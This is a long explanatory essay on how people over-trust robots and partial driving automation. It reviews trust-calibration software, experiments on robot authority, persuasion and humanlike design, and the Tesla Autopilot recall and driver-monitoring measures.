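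The estimate is weakest for a first-time user. Guo and Yang's model starts from the pattern among earlier users and adjusts it as the new person reports their trust. A visitor to a building has reported nothing, so the model has only that pattern to use, and it can be badly wrong for an individual. Four of the 39 people in the drone data almost always reported very low trust, while others fluctuated so much that the model couldn't follow them. Observing behaviour also takes time. Okamura and Yamada's software needed at least two choices to detect over-trust, and by the second wrong turn an evacuee may already have passed the safe exit.

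An emergency may also end before the robot can see whether its cue worked and try again. The drone's cues appeared after participants had chosen, so participants could use them at the next checkpoint, but an evacuee may not get a second choice.

For a single urgent decision, though, the robot may not need to estimate trust. If the software finds that the marked exit is the better choice, the robot should send everyone there, including people who doubt its directions. Trust estimates are more useful over months of work with the same people. A nurse who checks a hospital robot's deliveries doesn't need a daily reminder, while a colleague who has stopped checking might.

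### What monitoring reveals about people

The robot has to keep watching the colleague to notice that they have stopped checking. Guo and Yang warn that brain and eye sensors can be intrusive and that their data can be hard to obtain. A log of accepted advice needs no special hardware, but it can still be sensitive. It could become a record of how careful each employee is at work, or show which residents of a home take whatever pills the robot hands them.

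Such a record also identifies people who are easy to persuade. A robot can use the same estimate to warn someone who trusts it too much or to choose the best moment to sell them something. Little would have to change between these uses, since one of Chen and colleagues' planners lowers trust and another raises it using the same model of the person. Makers could reduce the risk by keeping the estimate on the robot, deleting it after a short time and using it only for safety. People who work with a robot every day can agree to monitoring in advance, as drivers might when a car checks whether their hands are on the wheel, but a visitor who first meets a guide robot during a fire can't.

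### When the robot doesn't know it is wrong

Adaptive trust calibration compares a person's trust with the robot's estimate of its own reliability, which may be wrong. Suppose a guide robot's map doesn't show that builders have blocked a staircase. Its software estimates its reliability at 0.95, but the true value is 0.40. A visitor's trust of 0.91 exceeds the robot's true reliability by 0.51, but the software calculates a gap of −0.04 and so gives no cue.

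A more cautious visitor could be worse off than if the robot had no trust model. If their trust is 0.70, the software calculates a gap of −0.25 and classifies them as under-trusting. The same error that makes the directions dangerous then causes the robot to encourage the visitor to follow them.

Ding and colleagues set their chatbot's initial score to 0.925, its language model's score on a general-knowledge test called MMLU. Participants' initial trust scores were between 0.54 and 0.75, so the software classified all 15 people as under-trusting before they had used the chatbot. Its standard message for under-trust told people that the system generally performs well and that they could rely on it. The MMLU score was not good evidence that this was true for legal or financial work.

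An independent source of information can reveal errors that the robot would miss on its own. Smoke detectors on the staircase, a recent inspection or an operator watching a camera could reveal a blocked route that the robot's map doesn't show. Designers could also make the robot quicker to lower people's trust than to raise it, so that it encourages people to follow it only where somebody has measured its reliability in similar conditions.

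Ding and colleagues recommend that a system either base its initial score on evidence about the kind of task or make no judgement about trust until it has enough evidence. A guide robot that followed this advice could still describe its limits, but it wouldn't treat a visitor's hesitation as a fault to correct, because the visitor may have stopped after seeing flames that the robot's camera missed.

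## How commanding, likeable and humanlike should a robot be?

Even if a robot can't measure how much a visitor trusts it, its designers still have to choose its tone of voice, shape, manner and perhaps a label. These choices affect how many people follow it, whether or not it is right. A rescue robot can only save people if they follow it, but it can also lead them all the wrong way.

*Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Chang, Rea and colleagues, 2025) describes robots at both extremes of authority. One asked people to keep a safe distance from one another, and people ignored it. Another directed people to a different exit by following them closely, speaking in a low, dominating voice and opening its arms to block their way. Chang and colleagues think such harsh behaviour could be inappropriate or counterproductive in a school or hospital.

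### Robots in charge and robots that help

People usually take more notice of a human authority figure than of a peer. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested whether the same is true of robots. They distinguished formal authority, which comes from a role such as teacher or boss, from real authority, which comes from control over things like rewards and punishments.

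In the experiment, 32 people did memory and attention tasks with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. They gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, these people knocked on the door, heard Pepper invite them in and found no human in the room. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. Everyone did the tasks both with Pepper offering money for right answers and with Pepper penalising wrong ones.

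Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than when it was in charge. Popular Science reports that as a helper, it succeeded about 60% of the time with both men and women. When it was in charge, it succeeded about 45% of the time with women and 25% with men. Pepper also persuaded people more when it offered rewards than when it imposed penalties.

Saunderson and Nejat suggest three reasons why authority backfired. People may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority, since most had no history with social robots and little sense of sharing an identity or goals with one. They may have found its behaviour domineering. They may also have felt that the robot threatened their autonomy, which Saunderson thinks could explain why men resisted it more.

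The researchers explain the effect of rewards with prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. If participants saw Pepper's answer as the safer option, they would choose it more often when a reward was at stake. But according to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, the rewards came first, so people may also have become less willing to listen as the session went on.

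The experiment was small, and each figure for men or women in a given role comes from fewer than 16 people. The two groups also differed in more than Pepper's role. Saunderson saw that most people in the authority group were visibly uncomfortable at first, because they expected to find a person in the room. The helper group had met a human researcher who vouched for the robot, so the helper may have been persuasive partly because of his authority.

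Even if the result holds more widely, making a robot less commanding wouldn't necessarily protect people from over-trust. If the robot's suggestions are worse than people's initial answers, a robot helper that changes 60% of those answers does more harm than a robot boss that changes 35%. Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts* took the study as a warning that robots that pretend to be friends could be more manipulative than those that exert authority.

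Chang and colleagues later found another way to influence people without seeming to be in charge. They interviewed 11 researchers about how they keep participants from suspecting that a person is secretly operating a robot. The researchers usually limit what the robot can say and sense, and keep its movements and delays consistent. The team then did the opposite with their Pepper robot, which held open-ended conversations, paused for random lengths of time, moved at uneven speeds and seemed to know what people were doing without looking at them.

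In an online experiment with 942 people who watched videos of Pepper, these four behaviours made participants comply with more of its requests, even though they rated it as having less authority. Asking people how commanding a robot seems may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will obey it. None of the behaviours, such as pausing for a random length of time, was evidence that the robot was right.

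Emotional appeals have the same drawback. In an earlier experiment by Saunderson and Nejat with 200 people, two robots and a jar of jelly beans, emotional and logical appeals worked best, according to U of T Engineering. An emotional appeal might be "I'll be happy if you do this." Saunderson told Popular Science that such appeals influenced participants even though they knew the robot had no such feelings. His example of a logical appeal was "I can count perfectly, so this is the answer", but a robot that counts badly could also say this.

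### A delivery robot at a locked door

A robot can gain authority by appearing to have a job, even without a commanding manner. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports the dormitory experiment that Wagner and colleagues describe. A hidden operator had a small wheeled robot ask passers-by at two Harvard dormitories to let it through the locked doors. In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies with the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and added "I am making a delivery."

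| Robot and request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The delivery disguise made people on their own four times as likely to let the robot in. It made little difference to groups, which usually let in the plain robot too. Many people who met the plain robot called the situation "weird" and said they couldn't tell what it wanted. Almost everyone who met the disguised robot said it was delivering cookies. The disguise didn't make the robot more humanlike or forceful, but it let people see a reason for the robot to be there.

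Signs at every door told these people not to let strangers in, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email about thieves who followed residents inside. Yet only one person asked the robot whether it had a card to open the door. The robot only repeated its request, and that person's group let it in. Harvard's engineering school reported that this lack of questions troubled Booth.

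Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as over-trust, which is too broad if over-trust means misjudging the robot. Someone might correctly judge that a robot with a box of cookies is very unlikely to be dangerous. People also hold doors for other people. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas on 71 of 75 attempts. People may have let the robot in out of habitual politeness rather than any special trust in robots.

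Most people who mentioned a bomb had still let the robot through, but many of them may have thought of a bomb only afterwards. The interviewers asked those who had helped what concerns they had, and asked those who had refused why they didn't help. People are more likely to mention a bomb in answer to the first question, so the result probably overstates how readily people help a robot they already suspect. Booth and colleagues also suggest that people assumed somebody else, such as a security guard, would deal with the danger.

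The study compared entering with leaving to see whether people worried about security. People who were alone helped the plain robot leave twice as often as they helped it enter, but the difference was not statistically significant. Booth and colleagues conclude that people were equally likely to do both. But with only 10 and 16 people in the two groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

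A label on a guide robot can have the same effect as the cookie box. Booth and colleagues note that several participants in the staged fire at Georgia Tech gave the robot's illuminated "Emergency Guide Robot" sign as a reason for following it. But anyone can print such a sign, and a robot with a broken sensor can still display it. Designers could make the sign more informative by having it light up only when the robot is connected to the building's fire alarms and has passed a recent check. People would still need some way to tell a real sign from a copy.

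### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) measured how much a robot influences people when its advice is worthless. In two experiments, participants controlled a simulated drone that could fire a missile. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

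To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

After each answer a participant gave, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong and told them that the decision was theirs. Nobody told participants whether their answers were correct.

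| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 people online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

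When the robot agreed with people, they kept their answer about 98% of the time. When it disagreed, they would have done much better to ignore it, because it disagreed regardless of whether they were right, and they usually were. In the second experiment, people's final answers after a disagreement were less accurate than a coin toss.

The robot's physical presence made little difference. In the first experiment, some participants sat with a life-size humanoid that moved its face, arms and torso, while others saw the same humanoid projected onto a screen. Those who sat with the physical robot rated it as slightly more intelligent, at 4.09 out of five compared with 3.86, but were no more likely to change their answers.

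The second experiment compared three robots on a screen. People changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with a box-like machine that made the same spoken comments, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its advice as text. The two talking robots were significantly more influential than the one that used text, but only by three or four percentage points. Since the talking machine was about as influential as the humanoid, this small effect probably came from conversation rather than from a face and arms.

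Participants seem to have followed the robots because they thought them competent. In the second experiment, they rated the robots' ability at the task as 3.78 out of five and their own as 2.85. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent also changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people trusted the robots' judgement and were not just deferring to them. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, so some who had often changed their answers may have rated the robot highly to justify doing so.

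People who kept their answer despite a disagreement had started out more confident, averaging about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who changed it. People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so they may have been somewhat harder to persuade to kill than to hold fire.

Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty, because it admitted it could be wrong and then disagreed with them half the time. But a participant who thought they were guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree with them half the time, and couldn't tell it from a random one without being told any correct answers. Participants did over-trust the robot, since they expected it to be much more reliable than it was, but the experiment gave them little chance to find this out.

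This suggests that making robots look like machines may not prevent over-trust. It also differs from the later evacuation experiment at UC Merced, where people followed a humanoid about 20 percentage points more often than a less humanlike robot. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a robot suits the task, which could explain both results. A box with cameras looks well suited to recognising images, while a robot that can walk and point may look better suited to leading people out of a building.

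Describing a robot as a person may also affect how well people think they understand it. *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023) reports an experiment in which 51 people solved puzzles with an industrial robot arm. The instructions introduced the arm either as a colleague named Paul or as a tool called PR-5. General trust did not differ between the two descriptions, and it fell from about 85 to 64 out of 100 after the arm made an error. But people who worked with "Paul" rated the arm as more transparent (3.0 out of 4, compared with 2.6), although the arm and its behaviour were the same.

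People who wrongly believe they understand a robot may think they can predict its failures when they can't. The evidence for this is weak. Roesler recruited fewer people than planned. Participants also did not rate "Paul" as significantly more humanlike than PR-5, so it isn't clear why the name would have had this effect.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026), found signs that a warm, lively manner makes people less forgiving of a robot's errors, although designers often hope it will make them more forgiving. Fifty people held conversations and made joint decisions with the robot Pepper. It made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of them and stayed almost still with the other half, drawing on the same set of spoken responses for both groups.

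According to סרוגים, each person spent about two and a half hours with the robot, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. It behaved well for two sessions, but in the third it interrupted people, gave irrelevant answers, reasoned badly and kept asking them to repeat themselves.

The researchers asked people how much they trusted Pepper and recorded how much it influenced their decisions. They also measured oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, and used a forehead sensor to track oxygen levels in the front of the brain, which indicate how active that area is.

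Ayaz and colleagues report that errors reduced both trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The main difference was that when the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in a brain region that responds to broken expectations and in another that helps people work out what others intend. The still robot's errors produced no such pattern. People's oxytocin levels also rose during the expressive robot's errors, and people with higher levels trusted it less and took its advice less often.

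The researchers conclude that people treated the expressive robot's errors as social violations. In the version of their article in DT Next, an Indian news outlet, they suggest that a mistake looks mechanical when a still robot makes it, but that people judge a lively robot for the same mistake as they would a person. An interruption by a machine is probably just an error in detecting when you had finished, whereas a person who interrupts you may seem rude or careless.

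That interpretation is plausible but not yet well established. According to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, the brain results came from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns that a new experiment must then confirm. Participants were all young men, they met only one model of robot, and the sensor covered only the front of the brain. Researchers also can't tell exactly what someone is thinking from activity in a brain region.

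The behavioural results may be more useful to designers. Trust predicted how people behaved afterwards only with the expressive robot. If this holds for other robots, a warning that lowers trust may change people's behaviour more with an expressive robot than with a still one. The still robot lost influence too, so people could stop relying on it for reasons other than lower trust.

This study's findings and those of the UC Merced evacuations, in which a gesturing humanoid kept more followers than a plainer robot after both had taken two wrong turns, can both be true. Topoglu and colleagues measured how people's responses changed after errors, while the evacuation experiment compared how many people followed each robot once the errors were over. Suppose errors cut the share of people who follow a humanoid from 90% to 69%, and the share who follow a plainer robot from 55% to 49%. The humanoid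 would lose many more followers, but more people would still follow it if it led them towards the fire.

The robots also made different kinds of errors. George Mason University describes Pepper's as social missteps rather than mechanical breakdowns, whereas the evacuation robot took wrong turns and politely admitted them. If people become wary of expressive robots mainly because the robots behave rudely, that wariness won't protect them when a polite robot leads them the wrong way because its map is out of date.

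Danger may also affect how people judge a humanlike robot. Holbrook and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to see machines as humanlike automatically, and that it takes mental effort not to. If so, people under stress may be especially likely to treat a humanoid as a competent companion. The people who talked with Pepper had more than two hours and faced no emergency. Researchers could test this explanation by having the same expressive robot make the same errors with two groups, before a calm decision for one and before an emergency for the other.

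### Matching a robot's tone to its reliability

Suppose a building has two exits, and in each of 100 emergencies exactly one is safe. Each time, a robot directs one person to an exit, and it chooses the safe one in 90 of the emergencies. Anyone who ignores the robot takes the other exit. Ignoring a correct direction does as much harm as following a wrong one.

Suppose a robot directs 100 people and is right for 90 of them. If it uses a firm voice that people follow 90% of the time, 9 people ignore right directions and 9 follow wrong ones, for a total of 18 bad outcomes. If it uses a mild voice that people follow half of the time, 45 ignore right directions and 5 follow wrong ones, for a total of 50. The mild voice nearly halves the harm from over-reliance but causes far more harm overall.

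A robot could also speak firmly when its confidence is high and mildly when its confidence is low. Suppose it has low confidence in 8 of its 10 wrong directions and in some of its right ones.

| Robot's manner | Ignored a right direction | Followed a wrong direction | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always firm | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Always mild | 45.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Mild when in doubt, doubting 9 right directions | 12.6 | 5.8 | 18.4 |
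| Mild when in doubt, doubting 3 right directions | 10.2 | 5.8 | 16.0 |

In both of the last two rows, 4 people follow the 8 wrong directions the robot doubts, and 1.8 follow the 2 it fails to doubt. The rows differ in how many right directions the robot doubts. If it doubts 9, 4.5 people ignore those and 8.1 ignore the other 81. That makes 18.4 wrong choices in total, slightly more than if the robot had always been firm. If it doubts only 3, the total falls to 16.

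When the robot gives a direction mildly rather than firmly, the chance that someone follows it falls from 90% to 50%. On average, this prevents 0.4 bad outcomes for each wrong direction and causes 0.4 more for each right one. Using the mild voice when in doubt therefore reduces harm only if more than half of the directions the robot doubts are wrong. This is true however often people follow each voice, as long as they follow the firm one more and ignoring a right direction does as much harm as following a wrong one.

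If following a wrong direction does three times as much harm as ignoring a right one, becoming mild at each alarm reduces harm overall when more than a quarter of the alarms are correct. Many failure detectors wouldn't meet even that standard. The detector in the earlier example gave 19 timely warnings and 147 false alarms. A robot that became mild at every one of them would do more harm than good unless following a wrong direction was nearly eight times as harmful as ignoring a right one.

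A mild voice isn't always the best response to accurate doubt, either. In the last row of the table, the robot doubts 11 of its directions, and 8 of those are wrong. If there are only two exits, it should firmly send people to the other one whenever it doubts its first choice, which would cut the total harmed from 16 to 14.

Mildness is most useful when people have information the robot lacks. Suppose a robot in doubt tells people to look for smoke before they choose, and this helps them pick the safe exit 80% of the time. The total then falls to 12.7 if the robot doubts 3 correct directions and to 13.3 if it doubts 9, so needless doubts do much less damage when people can check for themselves.

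The example assumes that people follow a firm voice more than a mild one, which designers would have to test for each robot. In Saunderson and Nejat's experiment, people were less likely to follow the robot in charge, although its role differed as well as its tone. A first-time visitor may also hear the robot only once and have no other tone to compare, so the robot would have to state its uncertainty in words.

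### May designers use persuasion at all?

Young (2021), in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you*, argues that designing social robots to be humanlike can make them dangerously persuasive. The experiments give this view some support, because robots gained influence from a cookie box, an appeal to feelings they didn't have and pauses of random length. A manufacturer could use any of these to sell something or to get people to obey a broken robot.

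Others think some persuasion is necessary. Saunderson and Nejat hope that robots can help older people with tasks such as taking medicine, and advise designers to make the robots collaborative instead of dominant. Chang and colleagues argue that ignoring a robot can put the robot and the public at risk. They want people to follow a robot willingly because it seems capable, not out of fear. They compare their approach to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information, though their robot doesn't pretend to represent an authority.

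Holbrook gives users more of the responsibility, telling UC Merced that we need "a healthy skepticism about AI", especially in life-or-death decisions. He and his colleagues also consider the argument that developers should make AI reliable instead of trying to reduce trust in it. They accept this for narrow tasks where AI clearly outperforms people. They find it less convincing when a decision depends on understanding a whole situation, or when nobody can easily check afterwards who was right.

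A ban on all persuasion would be hard to apply, because every robot has some tone and appearance, and these influence people even when the designer doesn't intend it. Even a quiet voice can do harm in a fire if it leaves people standing in the smoke. Designers can still ask whether a method would work just as well when the robot was wrong, as an emotional appeal or a reassuring face would. A firm voice is easier to justify if the robot uses it only in conditions where tests have shown the robot to be more reliable than people's own choices.

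Whether a robot should use a commanding voice depends partly on what people could lose by refusing. In a fire, someone who stops to argue with a robot that is right may die, and there may be no time to give reasons. A robot that reminds someone to take their pills usually has time to explain, and the person may have a good reason to refuse, such as a doctor's call that morning to change the dose. A more persuasive robot could talk them into taking the wrong dose.

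## What has partial driving automation shown about over-reliance?

Cars with partial driving automation steer and control their speed, but the driver must supervise at all times and be ready to overrule them. They are the most widely used machines that act physically under this kind of supervision. A single recall of Tesla's Autopilot covered about two million vehicles in the United States. Researchers can therefore study people who use the same machine for months on roads where a mistake can kill, which staged evacuations don't allow.

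### What a supervising driver has to do

A driver supervising partial automation has to watch the road, notice when the car won't handle something, and steer or brake in time. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, contrast this with more advanced automation, which lets the driver do other things and alerts them when to take over. A partly automated car may keep driving towards an object its sensors can't detect, without alerting the driver. This isn't necessarily a malfunction, since the car's manual may list such objects among the system's limits.

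Supervising automation becomes harder as the automation improves. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails and are then less able to take over when it does. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once every 100 hours, and the driver is inattentive a tenth of the time. A lapse will coincide with a problem only about once every 1,000 hours, and until that happens, the driver's experience will suggest that looking away is safe.

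### Drivers who saw the object and still hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether keeping drivers' attention on the road is enough to counter over-reliance. In the study, 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, supervised a car on a Swedish test track. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly for half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag in the lane about three seconds ahead.

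The first 30 participants received short instructions and no reminders to pay attention. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the vehicle in front swerved. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one person had begun to steer before it braked. But the instructions had told participants that the car could drive itself for the whole trip, so they had some reason to relax.

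For the other 76 participants, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual about the car's limits. The remaining 60 had taken a half-hour class, with videos, that explained that the car doesn't detect objects on the road. All 76 got reminders if they looked away for too long, and 30 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Crashed |
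|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. The reminders had worked in that nobody in the manual group looked away for more than eight seconds, and almost everyone was watching the road in the last two seconds before the object. But a reminder to look at the road can't correct a false belief about what the car will do. Many of the drivers who crashed expected the car to avoid the object. One almost steered around the garbage bag but held back because they thought the car would do it.

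Drivers who waited to see what the car would do used up the time they had to act. At 70 km/h, a car reaches an object 60 metres ahead in about three seconds, and it needs about 24 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who waits two seconds to see whether the car will brake has only about 21 metres left, which is too short to stop in, though they may still be able to steer around the object.

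Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed. Nine of the 30 people who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who took the same class without that rule. Two of those nine weren't holding the wheel as they approached the object, so about seven of the 28 people who were holding it crashed, or 25%. Pipkorn and colleagues studied video of the same drivers and found that the rule didn't make them steer earlier. With only 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit.

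Holding the wheel may help more with other kinds of failure. If a car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver with their hands on the wheel might resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car required drivers to hold the wheel if they ignored reminders to look at the road. With this requirement, more drivers responded successfully when the car drifted out of its lane.

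The class seems to have added little to the manual, since 27% of those who took the class crashed, compared with 31% of those who only read the manual. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up during the drive may override what people learned beforehand, much as weeks of success weakened the effect of the warning about the pet feeder. Seeing the car fail didn't protect everyone either. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted out of its lane for all 16 people in the manual group. Six of them didn't steer it back, and five of the 16 later hit the garbage bag.

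After the drive, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed and 25 avoided the object. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. The link between trust and behavior was very strong, but participants gave these ratings after they knew the outcome. Like participants in the staged fire, some may have inferred their trust from what they had just done.

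Attention also mattered. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of these drivers which found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Drivers who responded slowly to reminders also had a higher risk of crashing. A monitoring system could use these patterns to identify drivers at risk before anything goes wrong, even if it can't detect what they expect the car to do.

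Some of the people who crashed said that this was a controlled test and hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. People in the staged evacuations may also have assumed they were safe. The driving experiments also had no group that drove without automation, so they can't show how many people would have hit the object anyway. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) used a simulator to compare manual driving with partial automation, which engineers call Level 2. Drivers supervising the automation with their hands off the wheel responded to hazards later than people who were driving, and had less time left before a collision.

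### Showing drivers when the car is unsure

Like other robots, a car could try to correct a driver's false expectations by signaling when its automation is uncertain. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, a 2013 simulator experiment, tested an uncertainty symbol on drivers who were also busy with other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol had more time left to avoid a collision than drivers without it. They also knew more about how the automation could fail, yet rated it as more trustworthy. The higher trust did no harm here because these drivers also responded better to the failure.

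Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a finer display, with seven bars showing how uncertain the car was. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster when they had to, and spent longer on other tasks. This is a sensible way for drivers to divide their attention if the bars are accurate, but it makes them depend on the bars as well as the car.

In a later simulator experiment, a visual display of uncertainty helped drivers adjust their trust to the situation, but it significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. In another test, drivers performed worse when the car indicated uncertainty about its abilities.

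Like any confidence signal, these displays miss problems that the machine fails to detect. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also requires a supervising driver despite its name, has software that should alert the driver when the cameras can't see properly. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes in which US investigators found that this software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla later updated the software, but analysis indicated that the update would have affected only three of the nine. Drivers who had learned to look up when they heard an alert would have been at particular risk.

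### Checking that the driver is ready

A car can also monitor its driver. The simplest method is a sensor that measures the turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a set time, the software treats the driver as having let go. The sensor can miss hands that rest lightly on the wheel, and it can't distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is reading a phone.

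Drivers can find the hands-on-wheel check awkward too. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), one driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or making a call, until the car beeped and switched the automation off. Another found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

A camera facing the driver can check where they are looking and whether their eyes are open. If the driver doesn't respond to an alert, the alerts escalate. Victor and colleagues used this approach with the 60 people who took the class, but a researcher in the back seat watched a video of each driver and triggered the alerts by hand.

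| Alert | Eyes | Hands, for drivers who had to hold the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Written message | Mostly off the road for 17 seconds | Off the wheel for 5 seconds |
| Message with sound | One glance away of 3.4 seconds, or eyes closed for 3 | Off the wheel for 10 seconds |
| Notice that the automation is off, with a more urgent sound | One glance away, or eyes closed, for 15 seconds | – |

Even in 3.4 seconds, a car travelling at 70 km/h covers 66 metres, which is more than its distance from the object when the vehicle in front revealed it. A driver who looked down at that moment could hit the object before the system sounded an alert. A shorter limit would catch more lapses but also produce more alerts that drivers find unnecessary.

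If drivers keep ignoring alerts, the car can lock them out of the automation for a time. This gives them a reason to watch the road even if they think they don't need to. But a lockout wouldn't have prevented the crashes in which participants were looking at the object and holding the wheel, because they were doing everything the monitoring system could check.

A maker can avoid that weakness by limiting where the automation works. If it functions only on highways without junctions or traffic lights, drivers can't over-rely on it at a junction, whatever they believe about it. For this to work, the maker has to know where the system is unreliable, and the car has to detect what kind of road it is on.

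Other researchers have tried reversing the roles, so that the person drives and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. The car doesn't announce that it has taken control, because the researchers hope this will keep drivers from coming to rely on the backup.

Rules on these measures differ between countries. Pipkorn and colleagues report that UN rules from 2017 that apply in Europe require a car to show a warning once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 15 seconds and to add a sound at 30 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 400 metres in the first 15 seconds. Most US states had no specific ban on driving with hands off the wheel. The UN has since adopted a separate regulation for driver control assistance systems, which assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible.

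The test-track results suggest that regulators should judge such systems partly by whether drivers intervene when the car doesn't, because a quarter of drivers could still wait for the car to brake even if a system passed every check that their hands were on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla added several of these measures to Autopilot under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes an investigation of crashes, drivers' behaviour and the technology that keeps drivers engaged.

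Investigators who looked at roughly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was on found that it gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to misuse in situations it might not be able to handle, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* (2024). Tesla filed a recall in December 2023, after two months of meetings with the regulator, NHTSA, and acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, all of which Tesla could make through software.

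| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers lose track of which functions are on | An optional setting that makes steering by hand switch off both functions |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring in the first moments of use |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs |
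| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in two models |

The first change deals with a kind of over-trust that attention checks can miss. In the original design, a driver could accidentally cancel the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the car continued to control its speed. The driver might then still expect the car to steer. With the new setting, the car also slows down noticeably when the steering cancels, which signals that the driver has to take over.

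Tesla let drivers keep using Autopilot on roads other than highways but checked their attention more strictly there. Its one-week suspension from Autopilot was also lenient. According to NHTSA, each forced switch-off follows three "strikes" for ignoring alerts or receiving too many, so a driver would need at least nine strikes to be suspended.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). By early May, it had counted 20 crashes in cars that had the new software. In nine, the car hit something in its path. In six, it lost grip, and in five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering.

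The setting meant to prevent that last kind of crash was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again while driving. When testers at NHTSA's research centre covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

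Twenty crashes don't show that the recall failed, because a count doesn't show whether crashes became more or less frequent. If drivers had covered 400 million miles with the new software, the rate would be one crash per 20 million miles, which investigators would need to compare with the rate before the recall. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for mileage before and after the update, with and without Autopilot in use, and for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings. Those figures would still be hard to interpret, because people tend to use Autopilot on easier roads, and an update that made them use it less could reduce crashes without making anyone more attentive.

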